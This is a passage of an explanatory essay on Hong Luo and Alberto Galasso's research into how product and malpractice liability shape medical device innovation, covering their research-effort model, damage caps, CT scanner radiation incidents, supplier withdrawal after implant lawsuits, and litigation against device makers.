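# Hong Luo on product liability, innovation and artificial intelligence

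## Hong Luo's question and the basic model of liability and innovation

Hong Luo is an economist at the University of Toronto who studies why firms develop some new technologies and not others. In one line of work, nearly all of it with the Toronto economist Alberto Galasso, she examines how lawsuits over product injuries affect innovation. A company that can be sued may invent less, or invent different things. Most of Galasso and Luo's evidence comes from medical devices. *Punishing Robots* (2019) sets out the reasoning behind their work in a small model and applies it to robots and artificial intelligence.

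Luo grew up in China, earned degrees in finance and economics in Beijing, and did her doctorate at New York University's Stern School of Business. According to her curriculum vitae, *Hong Luo* (2011), she expected to join Harvard Business School in July of that year. She has been an associate professor with tenure at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management since September 1, 2024, according to the university's *Appointments and Status Changes Report* (2024).

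Luo's early research dealt with Hollywood screenwriters, who can pitch a storyline or finish the script before they try to sell it. In *When to Sell Your Idea* (2014), she showed that buyers are reluctant to meet unproven sellers about early-stage ideas, so those sellers must either develop an idea fully or drop it. Experienced sellers can meet buyers at any stage, and they sell their worse ideas early and their better ones late. *Judgment Aggregation in Creative Production* (Luo, Macher and Wahlen, 2021) is about how to pool many industry experts' opinions of movie ideas. She has also worked on intellectual property, including two field experiments on copyright enforcement with Julie Holland Mortimer. Liability law is related to these subjects because it also changes what an idea is worth to the firm that might develop it.

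### Torts, fault and compensation

A tort is a wrongful act causing harm for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Product liability is the part of tort law that applies to makers and sellers of products with harmful defects. General Motors, for instance, paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths. Malpractice liability applies to physicians whose negligence harms a patient.

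The legal standard also matters. Under negligence, an injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe damages however careful it was. *An Rx for the Product Liability Epidemic*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that courts extended strict liability to defects that firms could not have known about at the time of manufacture. This complaint is relevant to innovation because a new product is more likely to have unknown defects than one that has been in use for twenty years.

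Tort law is meant to compensate the injured and to deter people from injuring others. W. Kip Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that if damages equal the value of the harm, the firm bears the full cost of its unsafe products and has a reason to make safer ones. Whether the same pressure also discourages firms from developing new products is the older and more contested question.

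### Porter's claim and the first large test of it

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known statement of the pessimistic view in *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990). He wrote that product liability in the United States "is so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation", and recommended a systematic overhaul. Legal scholars use the term "chilling effect" for a fall in innovation caused by the fear or the cost of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo note that this idea helped shape the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a medical device case, and that advocates of limits on lawsuits rely on it in Congress.

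For a long time the evidence behind it was mostly testimony. In *Freedom, Responsibility, and Risk*, La Fetra (2003), a lawyer who favours such limits, quotes Porter and supports the claim with a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives at large companies. Of these, 62% agreed that innovation and experimentation had been constrained in the previous few years, and 91% of those who agreed named fear of liability suits as the leading impediment, so somewhat more than half of all the executives blamed lawsuits. This is weak evidence, because executives have reason to dislike lawsuits whatever the effect on research, and the survey did not measure research. Peter Huber and Robert Litan did somewhat better in *The Liability Maze* (1991), which brought together experts on five sectors where liability ought to matter most. The experts worked largely from surveys and case histories. They agreed that they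 needed more data but were otherwise far from a consensus.

Viscusi and Michael Moore supplied some evidence in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). They compared expected liability insurance costs with R&D intensity, meaning research spending relative to sales, at large US manufacturing firms in several industries between 1980 and 1984. At low and moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs did more research, contrary to what Porter's argument predicted. The relationship turned negative only where liability costs were very high. Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability costs raised R&D intensity by 15 percent for a firm with average liability costs.

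Their explanation was that firms facing lawsuits spend money on designing safer products. The evidence supports this, because the link showed up mainly in product research and much less in process research, which makes manufacturing cheaper or faster. If the link existed simply because research-heavy firms tended to buy more insurance, it should have appeared in both kinds of research.

Still, this is a correlation, and causation could run the other way. A firm that launches many untried products does a lot of product research, and its insurer may well charge it more for that reason. The contrast between product and process research does not rule this out.

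Galasso and Luo's own studies use difference-in-differences, a method that guards better against this problem. It compares the change over time in a group affected by some event with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose a wave of lawsuits hits one class of device. Patents in that class fall from 100 a year to 95, while patents in a similar class that faced no lawsuits rise from 100 to 110. A before-and-after comparison would put the loss at 5 patents a year, but difference-in-differences puts it at 15, because it assumes that the first class would also have grown by 10 without the lawsuits. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the event. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still unproven. Galasso and Luo used the method to compare patents for medical implants with patents for other devices, after lawsuits frightened the implant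 makers' suppliers.

### The model

The model in *Punishing Robots* describes one firm with one decision to make. The firm already sells a product built on an old technology, O, and can try to develop a new one, N. Each technology has an expected profit, b, before any liability costs, and a probability, r, that use of the product will injure someone. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. Then there is H, the expected liability cost to the firm when an injury happens, which combines the chance of a lawsuit with what the suit would cost. The firm's expected profit from a technology is therefore

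b − r·H

Galasso and Luo expect H to be above zero even for a fully insured firm, because a lawsuit takes up employees' time and hurts the firm's reputation. H remains above zero even if the firm wins in court. Viscusi, in an encyclopedia entry on liability, gives the example of G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending itself against four lawsuits over its Copper-7 intrauterine device. Annual sales of the device were only $11 million, and Searle discontinued it.

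To develop the new technology the firm chooses a research effort, x, which is also its probability of success. Effort x costs x²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. If the research succeeds, the firm sells N. If it fails, the firm goes on selling O. Its expected payoff is

x·(bN − rN·H) + (1 − x)·(bO − rO·H) − x²/2

Raising x slightly brings the firm a slightly better chance of earning N's profit in place of O's. The gain per unit of effort is the gap between those two profits, and the cost per unit is x itself. The firm does best where the two are equal, which gives

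x* = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)·H

The first bracket is the new technology's commercial advantage, and the second is its safety advantage. H multiplies only the second, so a rise in liability costs increases research on technologies safer than the one now in use and reduces research on riskier ones. Higher liability increases research even on a dangerous new technology if the one it would replace is more dangerous. If N and O are equally risky, H has no effect on research.

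For example, suppose the old technology has b = 0.5 and r = 0.2. The firm could work on a riskier but more lucrative replacement, with b = 0.8 and r = 0.4, or on a safer one that earns barely more than the old technology, with b = 0.55 and r = 0.1. The efforts below are calculated separately for each replacement, as if it were the only one available.

| Liability cost per injury (H) | Profit from the old technology | Effort on the riskier replacement | Effort on the safer replacement |
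|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

At H = 0.5, the riskier replacement would attract twice as much effort as the safer one. The two would attract equal effort at an H of about 0.83, and by H = 1.5 the riskier project would have been abandoned. Porter would seem right to someone who counted only the abandoned project, and wrong to someone who counted only the safer one.

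Liability can also decide whether a project happens at all. The firm invests only if bN − bO is greater than (rN − rO)·H. For the riskier replacement, the profit advantage is 0.3 and the extra risk is 0.2, so research stops once H reaches 1.5. If that technology earned 0.95 instead of 0.8, research would continue until H reached 2.25. Galasso and Luo conclude that liability matters most for technologies whose commercial advantage is modest, and that a modest change in liability will seldom stop a highly profitable technology unless it is extremely risky. Liability can also lead a firm to invest in a safer technology that earns slightly less than the old one. If b = 0.45 and r = 0.1, for example, the firm would do no research until H passed 0.5.

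Liability can make a firm worse off even when it leads the firm to do more research. In the example with the safer replacement, the firm's research effort doubles as H rises from 0.5 to 1.5, but its expected payoff falls from about 0.41 to 0.22. This is another reason to be cautious about the executive survey, since managers could sincerely complain about lawsuits even if lawsuits were leading their firm to do more research.

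Higher liability encourages innovation in this model only if the firm already sells an older, riskier product. A start-up with nothing on the market has no existing liability to reduce, so the formula becomes bN − rN·H, and higher liability always lowers its effort. With the safer technology from the example, a start-up's effort would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 over the same range of H in which the established firm's effort doubles. Galasso and Luo do not spell this out, but it follows from their set-up, and it matters in any industry where newcomers do much of the inventing.

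Letting the firm withdraw its old product also brings the model closer to Viscusi and Moore's result. The model so far assumes that the firm keeps selling O however costly the lawsuits become, but real firms withdraw products, as Searle did. In the example, the old product stops making money at H = 2.5, and if the firm can drop it at that point, it becomes in effect a start-up. Research on the safer replacement rises to 0.30 at H = 2.5, then declines to zero at H = 5.5. This matches the pattern Viscusi and Moore found, with more research at low and moderate liability costs and less at very high ones. The example shows that a safety motive and a chilling effect can both operate on the same firm at different levels of H, but not that withdrawals explain Viscusi and Moore's data.

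### What the model leaves out

The model measures research effort but not whether that effort is worthwhile. Stopping work on the riskier replacement could harm or benefit the public, depending on how much the product would help its users and how badly it would hurt them, and the formula includes neither quantity. Galasso and Luo say they are not judging the liability system as a whole. For that they refer readers to, among others, Polinsky and Shavell (2010), who compare the system's benefits with its costs in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* and find the case for it weak for a wide range of products. Polinsky and Shavell argue in part that firms would often improve safety without liability, since dangerous products can lose customers. In the model's terms, b already includes some of the penalty for danger. Where that is so, a high H could lead to a lot of safety research and still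 have costs that exceed its benefits.

Galasso and Luo also set aside insurance markets and contracts, but acknowledge that both would change the results. An insurer that charges every firm in an industry the same premium weakens the reward for being safer. A contract in which a manufacturer promises to cover its supplier's legal costs shifts H, along with the research incentives, from the supplier to the manufacturer.

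The model leaves out uncertainty about what courts will decide, and this is the omission most relevant to Porter's criticism. Porter called American liability both extreme and uncertain, but H is an average, so it captures only how extreme liability is. A certain bill of 1 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a bill of 100 produce the same H and so the same research effort. A small company that the larger bill would bankrupt might not see them as equivalent.

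The model also gives old and new technologies the same H, which assumes that an injury costs the firm as much in court whichever product caused it. La Fetra argues that liability threatens precisely those firms that depart from current technology. Judges and juries might well be harsher on an unfamiliar design than on one the whole industry uses. If so, the safety term becomes rO·HO − rN·HN, with a separate liability cost for each technology, and liability can discourage research even on a safer product. If an injury from the earlier example's safer replacement, which has half the old product's injury risk, cost the firm more than twice as much in court as an injury from the old product, the firm would do less research on the replacement than if there were no liability.

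## When users' fear of lawsuits or harm creates demand for safer technology

The basic model puts the whole liability cost on the firm that makes the product, but users can be at risk too. A surgeon whose patient suffers nerve damage during an operation may face a malpractice claim even if every instrument worked perfectly, so surgeons have a reason to pay for equipment that makes such injuries rarer. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied this demand channel, in which lawsuits against users change what users want to buy and therefore what inventors work on.

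### Physicians as buyers of safety

In Galasso and Luo's model, a physician's payoff from using a technology is b − r·H, where b is the expected benefit to the patient, r is the probability of a bad outcome, and H is the physician's expected loss from malpractice disputes if one occurs. H stays above zero even for insured physicians, as it does for insured firms. In data from one nationwide insurer, the average physician spent about 11 percent of a forty-year career with an unresolved claim.

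The physician can use the old technology, O, for free. The most an inventor can charge for a new one, N, is therefore the difference between the two:

price = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)·H

The inventor's best research effort equals this price. The formula is the same as the one for the established firm in the basic model, but the inventor doesn't need to own a risky old product to gain from higher liability, because the physician is already using one. A start-up can therefore profit by selling physicians safer technology that reduces their risk of lawsuits.

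Suppose the old technology has b = 0.5 and r = 0.4, and H is 0.5. A safer device with b = 0.45 and r = 0.1 benefits patients slightly less, but the physician would pay up to 0.10 for it. The physician would not buy a riskier device with b = 0.6 and r = 0.7. If the state then limits malpractice awards and H falls to 0.1, the physician no longer wants the safer device at any price and would pay up to 0.07 for the riskier one. Galasso and Luo call the lost demand for the safer device "defensive adoption". Before the limit, the chilling effect had suppressed demand for the riskier device.

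Which of the two is larger depends on how risky the old technology is. Galasso and Luo assume that ideas for new technologies are spread evenly over every combination of benefit and risk between 0 and 1. An idea with risk rN finds a buyer if its benefit exceeds bO − H·(rO − rN). Since the average rN is one half, the share of ideas that physicians would adopt is

1 − bO + H·(rO − ½)

A fall in H therefore reduces adoption when the old technology is riskier than the average new idea, and Galasso and Luo show that total research effort also falls in that case. Nobody can observe whether rO is above one half in a real field of medicine, so they test the looser prediction that limits on malpractice awards should reduce research most where malpractice claims are common.

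### Damage caps and device patents

The test in the 2016 working paper covers the fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1985 to 2005. In those years, 25 states introduced or removed damage caps, which limit awards for noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo assigned each medical device patent to the first inventor's home state and the year of application. They then compared changes in patenting in states that changed their laws with changes in other states.

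With a cap in place, a state's inventors applied for about 14 percent fewer medical device patents. The median without a cap was 28 applications a year, so a state at that level would lose about four. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo put the drop at 15 percent, which some versions of the regression also give. A method designed for count data gives only 9 percent, and a version with extra controls gives 17 percent.

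Galasso and Luo think it unlikely that legislatures passed caps for reasons connected with the device industry. Most of the laws cover injuries of every kind, and some followed the publicity over a woman who won more than two million dollars after spilling McDonald's coffee on herself. The result also held when Galasso and Luo dropped the three states whose caps covered only malpractice, the five states with the most device patents, or the ten largest patent holders. Patents for nonmedical measuring instruments, which malpractice law should not affect, showed no significant change.

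They also compared individual states with a weighted average of states that never had a cap, choosing the weights that best matched each state's record before its reform. Utah's comparison, for instance, is about two-thirds Maine and a quarter Minnesota. Among states that adopted a cap, the six with the most device patents fell below their comparisons by 22 to 52 patents a year, with most of the gap opening after five or six years. In ten smaller states, the average shortfall was about one patent. Texas and Ohio removed their caps and gained 48 and 63 patents a year relative to their comparisons. These gains are more persuasive than the declines, because a slow regional slump that happened to coincide with a cap would be unlikely to end when the cap did.

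The pattern across specialties also fits the model. Caps were associated with a 17 percent fall in patents in surgery and orthopedics, where about one physician in five faces a claim each year, but with no detectable change in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3 percent do.

Most of the caps also limit awards in product liability suits, so the fall in patents might reflect lower liability for manufacturers rather than for physicians. Galasso and Luo reply that federal preemption, the rule that US federal law overrides conflicting state law, shields manufacturers of FDA-reviewed devices from some state liability claims. That protection is narrower than they suggest. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court denied it to a device that had gone through the FDA's faster review route, which most devices use. Their better reply is that many devices that help physicians avoid claims,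 such as monitors or a steerable guidewire for narrow arteries, are unlikely to attract product liability suits, so a cap would save their makers little.

### Why would the effect be local?

Galasso and Luo found that caps in other states, weighted by the number of physicians there, made no measurable difference to inventors. Only caps within 500 kilometers showed even a weak negative effect. This is surprising because device companies sell across the country, so a cap in Utah ought to hurt a Minnesota inventor who sells to Utah's surgeons about as much as it hurts an inventor in Salt Lake City.

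Their explanation is that many device inventors are practicing physicians, whom the local law affects directly. Physicians were among the inventors on 19 percent of the device patents in their sample from 1990 to 1996. In those years, caps were associated with a 35 percent fall in patents involving physicians and a 19 percent fall in other device patents, though the second estimate is statistically uncertain. Inventors may also learn what doctors need mainly from doctors nearby. In a summary for the policy site VoxEU, *Physician liability and medical innovation* (2016), they call the link to physicians a conjecture.

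This answer is only partial, because physicians' patents are a minority and so account for roughly three-tenths of the total decline on these estimates. The rest of the decline still needs a local explanation.

The search for effects in other states could also have missed a national effect. If a cap in Texas reduces the demand that inventors everywhere face, patenting falls in every state in the same year, and the method removes changes common to all states in a given year. The 14 percent is best read as the additional fall in patenting in states that adopt a cap. Galasso and Luo acknowledge that effects on other states would make their estimate too low.

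### What was lost

Patents don't measure whether an invention reached the market or helped patients, and many useful changes to devices and procedures are never patented. Galasso and Luo answer that more valuable inventions are more likely to be patented, and that patents show when and where an invention began better than FDA records do. They also examined FDA applications for high-risk devices and found no significant effect of caps. They consider this consistent with their model, but warn that the applicant is often not the inventor, which would make any effect harder to detect. The study therefore does not show that caps left patients with fewer devices.

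Galasso and Luo also ranked the patents by how often later patents cited them, a common measure of technical value. They found large declines in the middle three fifths and no significant change in the lowest or highest fifth. This is consistent with their model, in which physicians reject poor devices whatever the law and buy middling ones largely to manage risk. Among excellent devices, a cap makes the safer ones less profitable and the riskier ones more profitable, and the two effects roughly cancel. In *Punishing Robots* they conclude that the welfare loss is "not as worrying" as the fall in numbers, because the number of highest-impact patents did not fall significantly.

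The estimates are too imprecise for that conclusion. For the most-cited fifth of patents, the central estimate is a fall of about 16 percent, slightly more than the overall average, but the margin of error runs from a fall of more than a third to a rise of a tenth. When Galasso and Luo divided the patents into tenths, they found significant declines up to the second-highest tenth.

A better reason to expect a small loss is that some defensive technology may protect physicians more than patients. Kessler and McClellan (1996) found that tort reforms cut spending on older heart patients by 5 to 9 percent without substantial effects on deaths or complications, so some of the care that doctors had provided out of fear probably did little good. Some of the missing devices could also have done little good. Citations cannot be used to determine whether this is so, and Galasso and Luo say they have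 not measured welfare.

### The CT scanner accidents

In the damage cap study, Galasso and Luo inferred that the missing patents were mostly for safer technology, but they did not sort patents by whether they improved safety. They did so in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), a study of computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles into cross-sections of the body. A risk-mitigating technology lowers the chance or severity of harm from a product or procedure.

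On October 8, 2009, the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. The hospital had reconfigured a scanner the year before to get a better view of blood flow. The FDA later counted about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, some of whom had noticed hair loss or reddened skin. *The New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years.

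The FDA found that the scanners, made by GE and Toshiba, would not have overexposed anyone if hospitals had followed the specifications. The courts cleared both companies of liability, as Galasso and Luo report in Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, and no liability rule changed. The study therefore measures how firms respond to publicity and perceived danger, and it is not direct evidence about liability. Fear of liability may still have influenced GE, since patients sued it as well as the hospital in October 2009 and the company could not have known at first how the case would end.

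In the 2019 working paper, Galasso and Luo identified eight patent categories related to radiation safety, such as shielding and exposure control. They compared these with 132 categories covering other features of the same kinds of machine. If the gap between the two groups had stayed as it was in 2005–09, each safety category would have averaged 1.63 patents a year in 2010–15. The actual average was higher by 1.78 patents a year, or about 110 percent.

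However, this comparison exaggerates the increase if firms moved engineers from image quality to radiation safety, because the comparison group would shrink as the safety group grew. Galasso and Luo therefore tried more distant comparison groups. The rise was between 56 and 87 percent when measured against diagnostic devices that use no radiation, such as MRI and ultrasound, or against medical implants. It was 36 percent, and only weakly significant, when they compared safety patents with implant patents and left out every firm active in both. Safety patenting rose under every comparison, but "more than doubled" is the highest estimate. The evidence covers only eight categories, and the yearly differences became statistically significant only in 2013.

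FDA records of new products show a similar pattern. After 2010, applications for radiation imaging devices rose about 30 percent relative to other devices in the same regulatory class. Most of the increase came from applications whose summaries contained the word "dose". Even if firms mentioned dose more often after a scandal without changing anything, that would not explain the rise in total applications.

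### Simple fixes and a revived method

Some of the new technology was simple. Manufacturers added dose displays, alerts for doses above a set threshold, and standardized dose records, many of them through new industry standards that followed the FDA's suggestions. According to an earlier draft of the study, even these features can disrupt a department's work, because an alert could require a supervisor to enter a reason and a passcode before the scan went ahead.

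The other response was to revive iterative reconstruction. For thirty years, scanners had converted X-ray data directly into an image using filtered back projection, which is fast but needs a high dose to produce a clear image. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at what the object looks like and repeatedly improves it, which can cut the dose by up to 80 or 90 percent. Engineers had known of the method since the 1970s but shelved it because it took about 45 minutes per slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. In 2014 it was still roughly ten times slower. The images also looked artificially smooth, and by one estimate radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. Even so, about half of the CT systems introduced after 2010 offered it, and the largest manufacturers adopted it fastest.

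Regulation does not explain this, because the FDA's suggestions and the industry standards covered only the simple fixes. Cheaper computing is harder to rule out. Iterative reconstruction needed faster computers to become practical, and GE and Siemens were already offering it in 2010, too soon for it to have come from research begun after the accidents. Galasso and Luo accept that the earliest products probably used existing technology. The publicity may have contributed more to sales of iterative reconstruction than to its invention.

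The behavior of hospitals and doctors is the best evidence that demand mattered. Among Medicare patients, the use of high-radiation procedures fell by about a fifth relative to other imaging. Over the same period, installations and major upgrades of CT scanners rose by about 25 percent relative to chest X-ray machines. Cheaper computing could explain the upgrades, but not the drop in scans. Some of the scans doctors stopped ordering were probably unnecessary, but others would have found disease, so it is unclear whether patients benefited.

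### Advice to device firms

Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, turned this research into advice for managers. A safety feature can earn money by raising what customers will pay or by reducing the firm's own legal costs, and they recommend that managers assess the two separately. Their advice is based on a literature review and case studies, and nobody has tested whether firms that follow it do better.

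| Type of safety feature | Raises what customers will pay | Protects the firm against suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Yes | Yes | Syringes with retractable needles |
| Differentiating | Yes | Little | Surgical robots |
| Defensive | Little | Yes | Childproof medicine containers |
| Ineffective | Little | Little | Seldom worth developing |

Defensive features are hard to sell because they often inconvenience the user. Many adults struggle to open childproof containers, and software that blocks a machine until it passes its quality checks slows a clinic down. Galasso and Luo suggest that firms teach customers about the hazard, as Johnson & Johnson does by sponsoring a charity that works to prevent injuries to children.

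Surgeons report more precision and fewer complications with surgical robots, yet Galasso and Luo found 253 federal product liability cases involving the robot maker Intuitive Surgical between 2009 and 2022. They argue that a rapidly changing design is an easier target for lawsuits than one backed by decades-old safety standards. This fits La Fetra's argument that liability threatens the firms that depart from current technology.

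They class iterative reconstruction as a core feature. Patients can sue a hospital that overexposes them, and a hospital that worries about such suits will pay more for a scanner that makes them less likely. This gives manufacturers a reason to offer safer scanners, even though the courts did not hold them liable for accidents with older ones and they would therefore seem to gain little legal protection themselves.

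## When lawsuits against suppliers and producers slow new products

A chemical company that sells an implant maker a few cents' worth of plastic can't reduce its risk of being sued by making the implant safer, the way a surgeon can buy a safer instrument or a scanner company can design a safer scanner. If injured patients sue the chemical company, its surest protection is to stop selling to implant makers. Large suppliers did this in the early 1990s, and Galasso and Luo (2019) examined what happened to new implants afterward in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*

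### Vitek, DuPont and the suppliers' retreat

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The FDA approved its product in 1983, and oral surgeons quickly adopted it. Several years later, they began to notice that the implants were fragmenting and that patients were losing bone. In January 1990, the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more, and in June, Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits.

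Patients then turned to DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and, unlike Vitek, had money. They filed 651 lawsuits on behalf of 1,605 implant recipients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. DuPont was sued even though legal doctrine already protected suppliers whose materials were not themselves defective, and even though it had long told customers that it did not make its materials for medical use.

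Lawsuits over silicone breast implants reached General Electric, Union Carbide and other silicone suppliers in the same period. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993, DuPont wrote to its customers that there was now "a very strong presumption against sales to customers making permanent implants". In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Such surveys deserve some suspicion, but the withdrawal of major suppliers makes this one more credible.

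### Why a supplier leaves

In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier sells one material both to implant makers and to a much larger group of other industries. At a price p, implant makers buy 1 − p units. The material costs nothing to produce, but each unit that goes into an implant brings the supplier an expected liability, l. Its profit from implants is therefore

(p − l)·(1 − p)

A slightly higher price earns more on the 1 − p units the supplier still sells but loses the margin, p − l, on the sales it gives up. The best price balances the two:

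p = (1 + l)/2

Sales are then (1 − l)/2. With no liability, the supplier charges 0.5 and sells 0.5 units. At l = 0.5 it charges 0.75 and sells 0.25, and once l reaches 1 it sells nothing, because no implant maker would pay a price that covers the risk. Only implant makers that can afford the material develop a device, and each spends a fixed amount doing so. Research on implants therefore falls in proportion to sales, even though the implant makers' own liability has not changed.

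A supplier loses little by leaving the implant market. One estimate from the period put polymer makers' revenue from implants at only 0.005 percent of their revenue from other markets. If profits were in the same proportion, leaving would cost a supplier about 1/20,000 of its profit, far too little to affect its research on new polymers.

In the basic model, by contrast, higher liability can increase research because the firm can develop a safer product. Here, the supplier can only choose its price and whether to sell.

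Suppliers could not easily have raised their prices enough to cover the legal risk. At five cents of polymer per device, a few thousand dollars of revenue implies fewer than about 100,000 jaw implants, so DuPont's legal costs came to at least $400 per implant. That is thousands of times the price of the polymer, though it might have been bearable as part of the price of an operation. Galasso and Luo point out that implant makers could often buy the same material through wholesalers, which made it hard to charge them a special price. Separate contracts with many small customers would have cost a lot relative to the profit, and after Vitek's failure the two sides would have struggled to agree on how large the risk was. Many of the suppliers that stayed demanded that customers promise to cover their legal costs and prove that they had the insurance or assets to do so.

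### The fall in implant patents

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They searched the text of each patent for words such as "implantable" and "prosthesis", and classed a patent subclass as implants if at least 80 percent of its patents matched. They left out jaw and breast implants, where most of the product failures and lawsuits had occurred. The two groups of subclasses followed similar trends before 1990. If that had continued, implant subclasses would have averaged 1.54 patents a year from 1990 onward. The actual average was 0.56 lower, a difference of 36 percent. They found no decline in patents for the affected polymers, even at DuPont. In the published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they also describe the effect on implants as large and the effect on polymers as insignificant.

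The implant makers might have cut back for other reasons, such as fear of being sued themselves or a loss of confidence among patients. Foreign firms are a useful comparison because they sold to the same American patients under the same liability laws, but had easier access to suppliers outside the United States. Their implant patents fell by about 0.11 per subclass a year relative to their other device patents, while those of American firms fell by about 0.45. American firms had more patents to begin with, but Galasso and Luo found the same pattern when they used logarithms to measure roughly proportional changes. They also found no significant drop in the number of implant operations in hospitals.

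The timing only partly fits their explanation. Implant patenting was already falling in 1990, two years before the Dow companies withdrew and three years before DuPont's letter. The early decline may reflect implant makers' worries about lawsuits or future shortages. The later decline fits better, since by 1995 the yearly shortfall in patenting was about four times as large as in 1990.

Some device firms could have moved their researchers from implants to other products, which would make the gap between the groups larger than the true loss. Galasso and Luo reran the comparison without firms that patented in both areas and concluded that such shifts explain at most 17 percent of the effect. Firms of every size patented less, though the drop was smaller at the six largest, perhaps because they could reassure suppliers with money or buy materials abroad. The decline included the most-cited fifth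 of patents. In the damage cap study, the clearest losses were among middling patents, many of which probably covered devices that physicians wanted for legal protection. A shortage of materials affects valuable devices too, so there is more reason to think that patients lost good implants.

The size of the loss is very uncertain. Galasso and Luo made what they call an illustrative calculation, combining their estimate of the fall in FDA applications with other economists' estimates of the benefit per operation from having one more device to choose from. For pacemakers, cardiac catheters, and artificial hips and knees, the loss comes to $11.9 billion a year. It would be $4.1 billion if each new device had reached only 20 percent of hospitals, the lowest rate among high-risk devices. They describe $4.1 billion as a minimum, but it uses the lowest value for only one of their assumptions. The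 benefit figures come from 2009 to 2015, long after the shortage, and the calculation doesn't fully count the injuries that patients avoided because some implants never reached them.

### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, after two filibusters and a presidential veto had stopped broader bills. The act exempts suppliers of raw materials and components for implants from liability if they had no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supplied was not defective. It also lets a supplier ask a court to dismiss it from a case early. Early dismissal matters more than the exemption itself, since DuPont had won at trial without the act but only after ten years of litigation. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the law in five cases and won all of them.

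Four or five years after the act, American firms' implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to other device patents. They did not rise above it, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo do not claim that the act caused the recovery, and the evidence that it did is weak. The difference between the periods before and after the act is significant only at the 10 percent level, and implant makers had spent the intervening years finding other materials and offering suppliers better contracts.

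They expect similar withdrawals wherever a large company sells a general-purpose input to many industries, the firms building risky products from it are small enough to go bankrupt, and nobody can predict the harm well enough to write a contract about it. They later applied this reasoning to AI. In the related case of vaccines, producers withdrew rather than suppliers. Several stopped making vaccines in the 1970s and 1980s, probably because their liability was out of proportion to what they could earn, and Congress limited that liability in 1986.

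### Lawsuits against producers

A company that makes most of its money from medical devices can't leave the industry as easily as DuPont could. Galasso and Luo (2026) studied lawsuits against these producers in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*. In the working paper version, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and focused on multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the pretrial stages of many similar lawsuits. Their data cover 37 of these litigations, with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the firms.

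They measured innovation by applications to the FDA for new devices. In years without litigation, a firm that was sued over a product category at some point in the period had a 37 percent chance of filing at least one application in that category. During litigation, the chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent. The drop came quickly and lasted throughout the litigation, typically about seven years. Applications returned to their earlier level around the second year after the litigation ended.

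Only 28 of the 2,089 product categories had any litigation, so the result depends on a small number of episodes. It also depends on which products are compared. When Galasso and Luo compared each litigated product only with the same firm's most similar products in the same year, the estimated fall was just under 10 percentage points and only weakly significant. Slightly broader comparison groups gave a fall roughly twice as large. The true decline may therefore be closer to a quarter than to 40 percent.

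A firm with a dangerous product on the market may delay its replacement because a new design can serve as evidence that the old one was defective. States differ on whether courts may admit such evidence, but lawyers advise clients to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. The firm may also wait to see what safety standard emerges from the case before investing. Regulators might even ban the whole category, as the FDA did in 1992 when it stopped the cosmetic use of silicone breast implants for 14 years. Galasso and Luo cite that ban when they advise managers to engage with legislators early. The pattern of delay supports these explanations over the possibility that safer devices simply take time to build. If engineering were the main obstacle, new products should have started to appear before the longer litigations ended, but they did not.

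The decline was not significantly different for firms that won in court, so losing doesn't seem to be what matters most. However, there were too few clear wins and losses for a precise comparison.

Other firms selling in the same category also slowed their product launches, by about 6 percentage points. On Galasso and Luo's estimates, this is closer to two-fifths of the defendants' decline than the half they describe. Launches did not slow in other categories, even closely related ones, and defendants launched slightly more products elsewhere in the same medical specialty, perhaps because they moved staff and money there. The defendants' patenting did not fall. They seem to have kept inventing while holding back products that might complicate the lawsuit.

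These findings are reassuring about large firms, which can face a lawsuit in one division while the others keep working. Galasso and Luo sampled the industry's leaders, so their findings are little evidence about small companies. At a company like Vitek, a wave of lawsuits ends the development of new products.

### Hidden injury reports and Riegel v. Medtronic

A dangerous device attracts lawsuits, but its maker might have paused to fix it even if nobody had sued. To separate the effect of lawsuits from the effect of the danger itself, Galasso and Luo looked for changes that affected how many lawsuits firms faced but not how dangerous their devices were.

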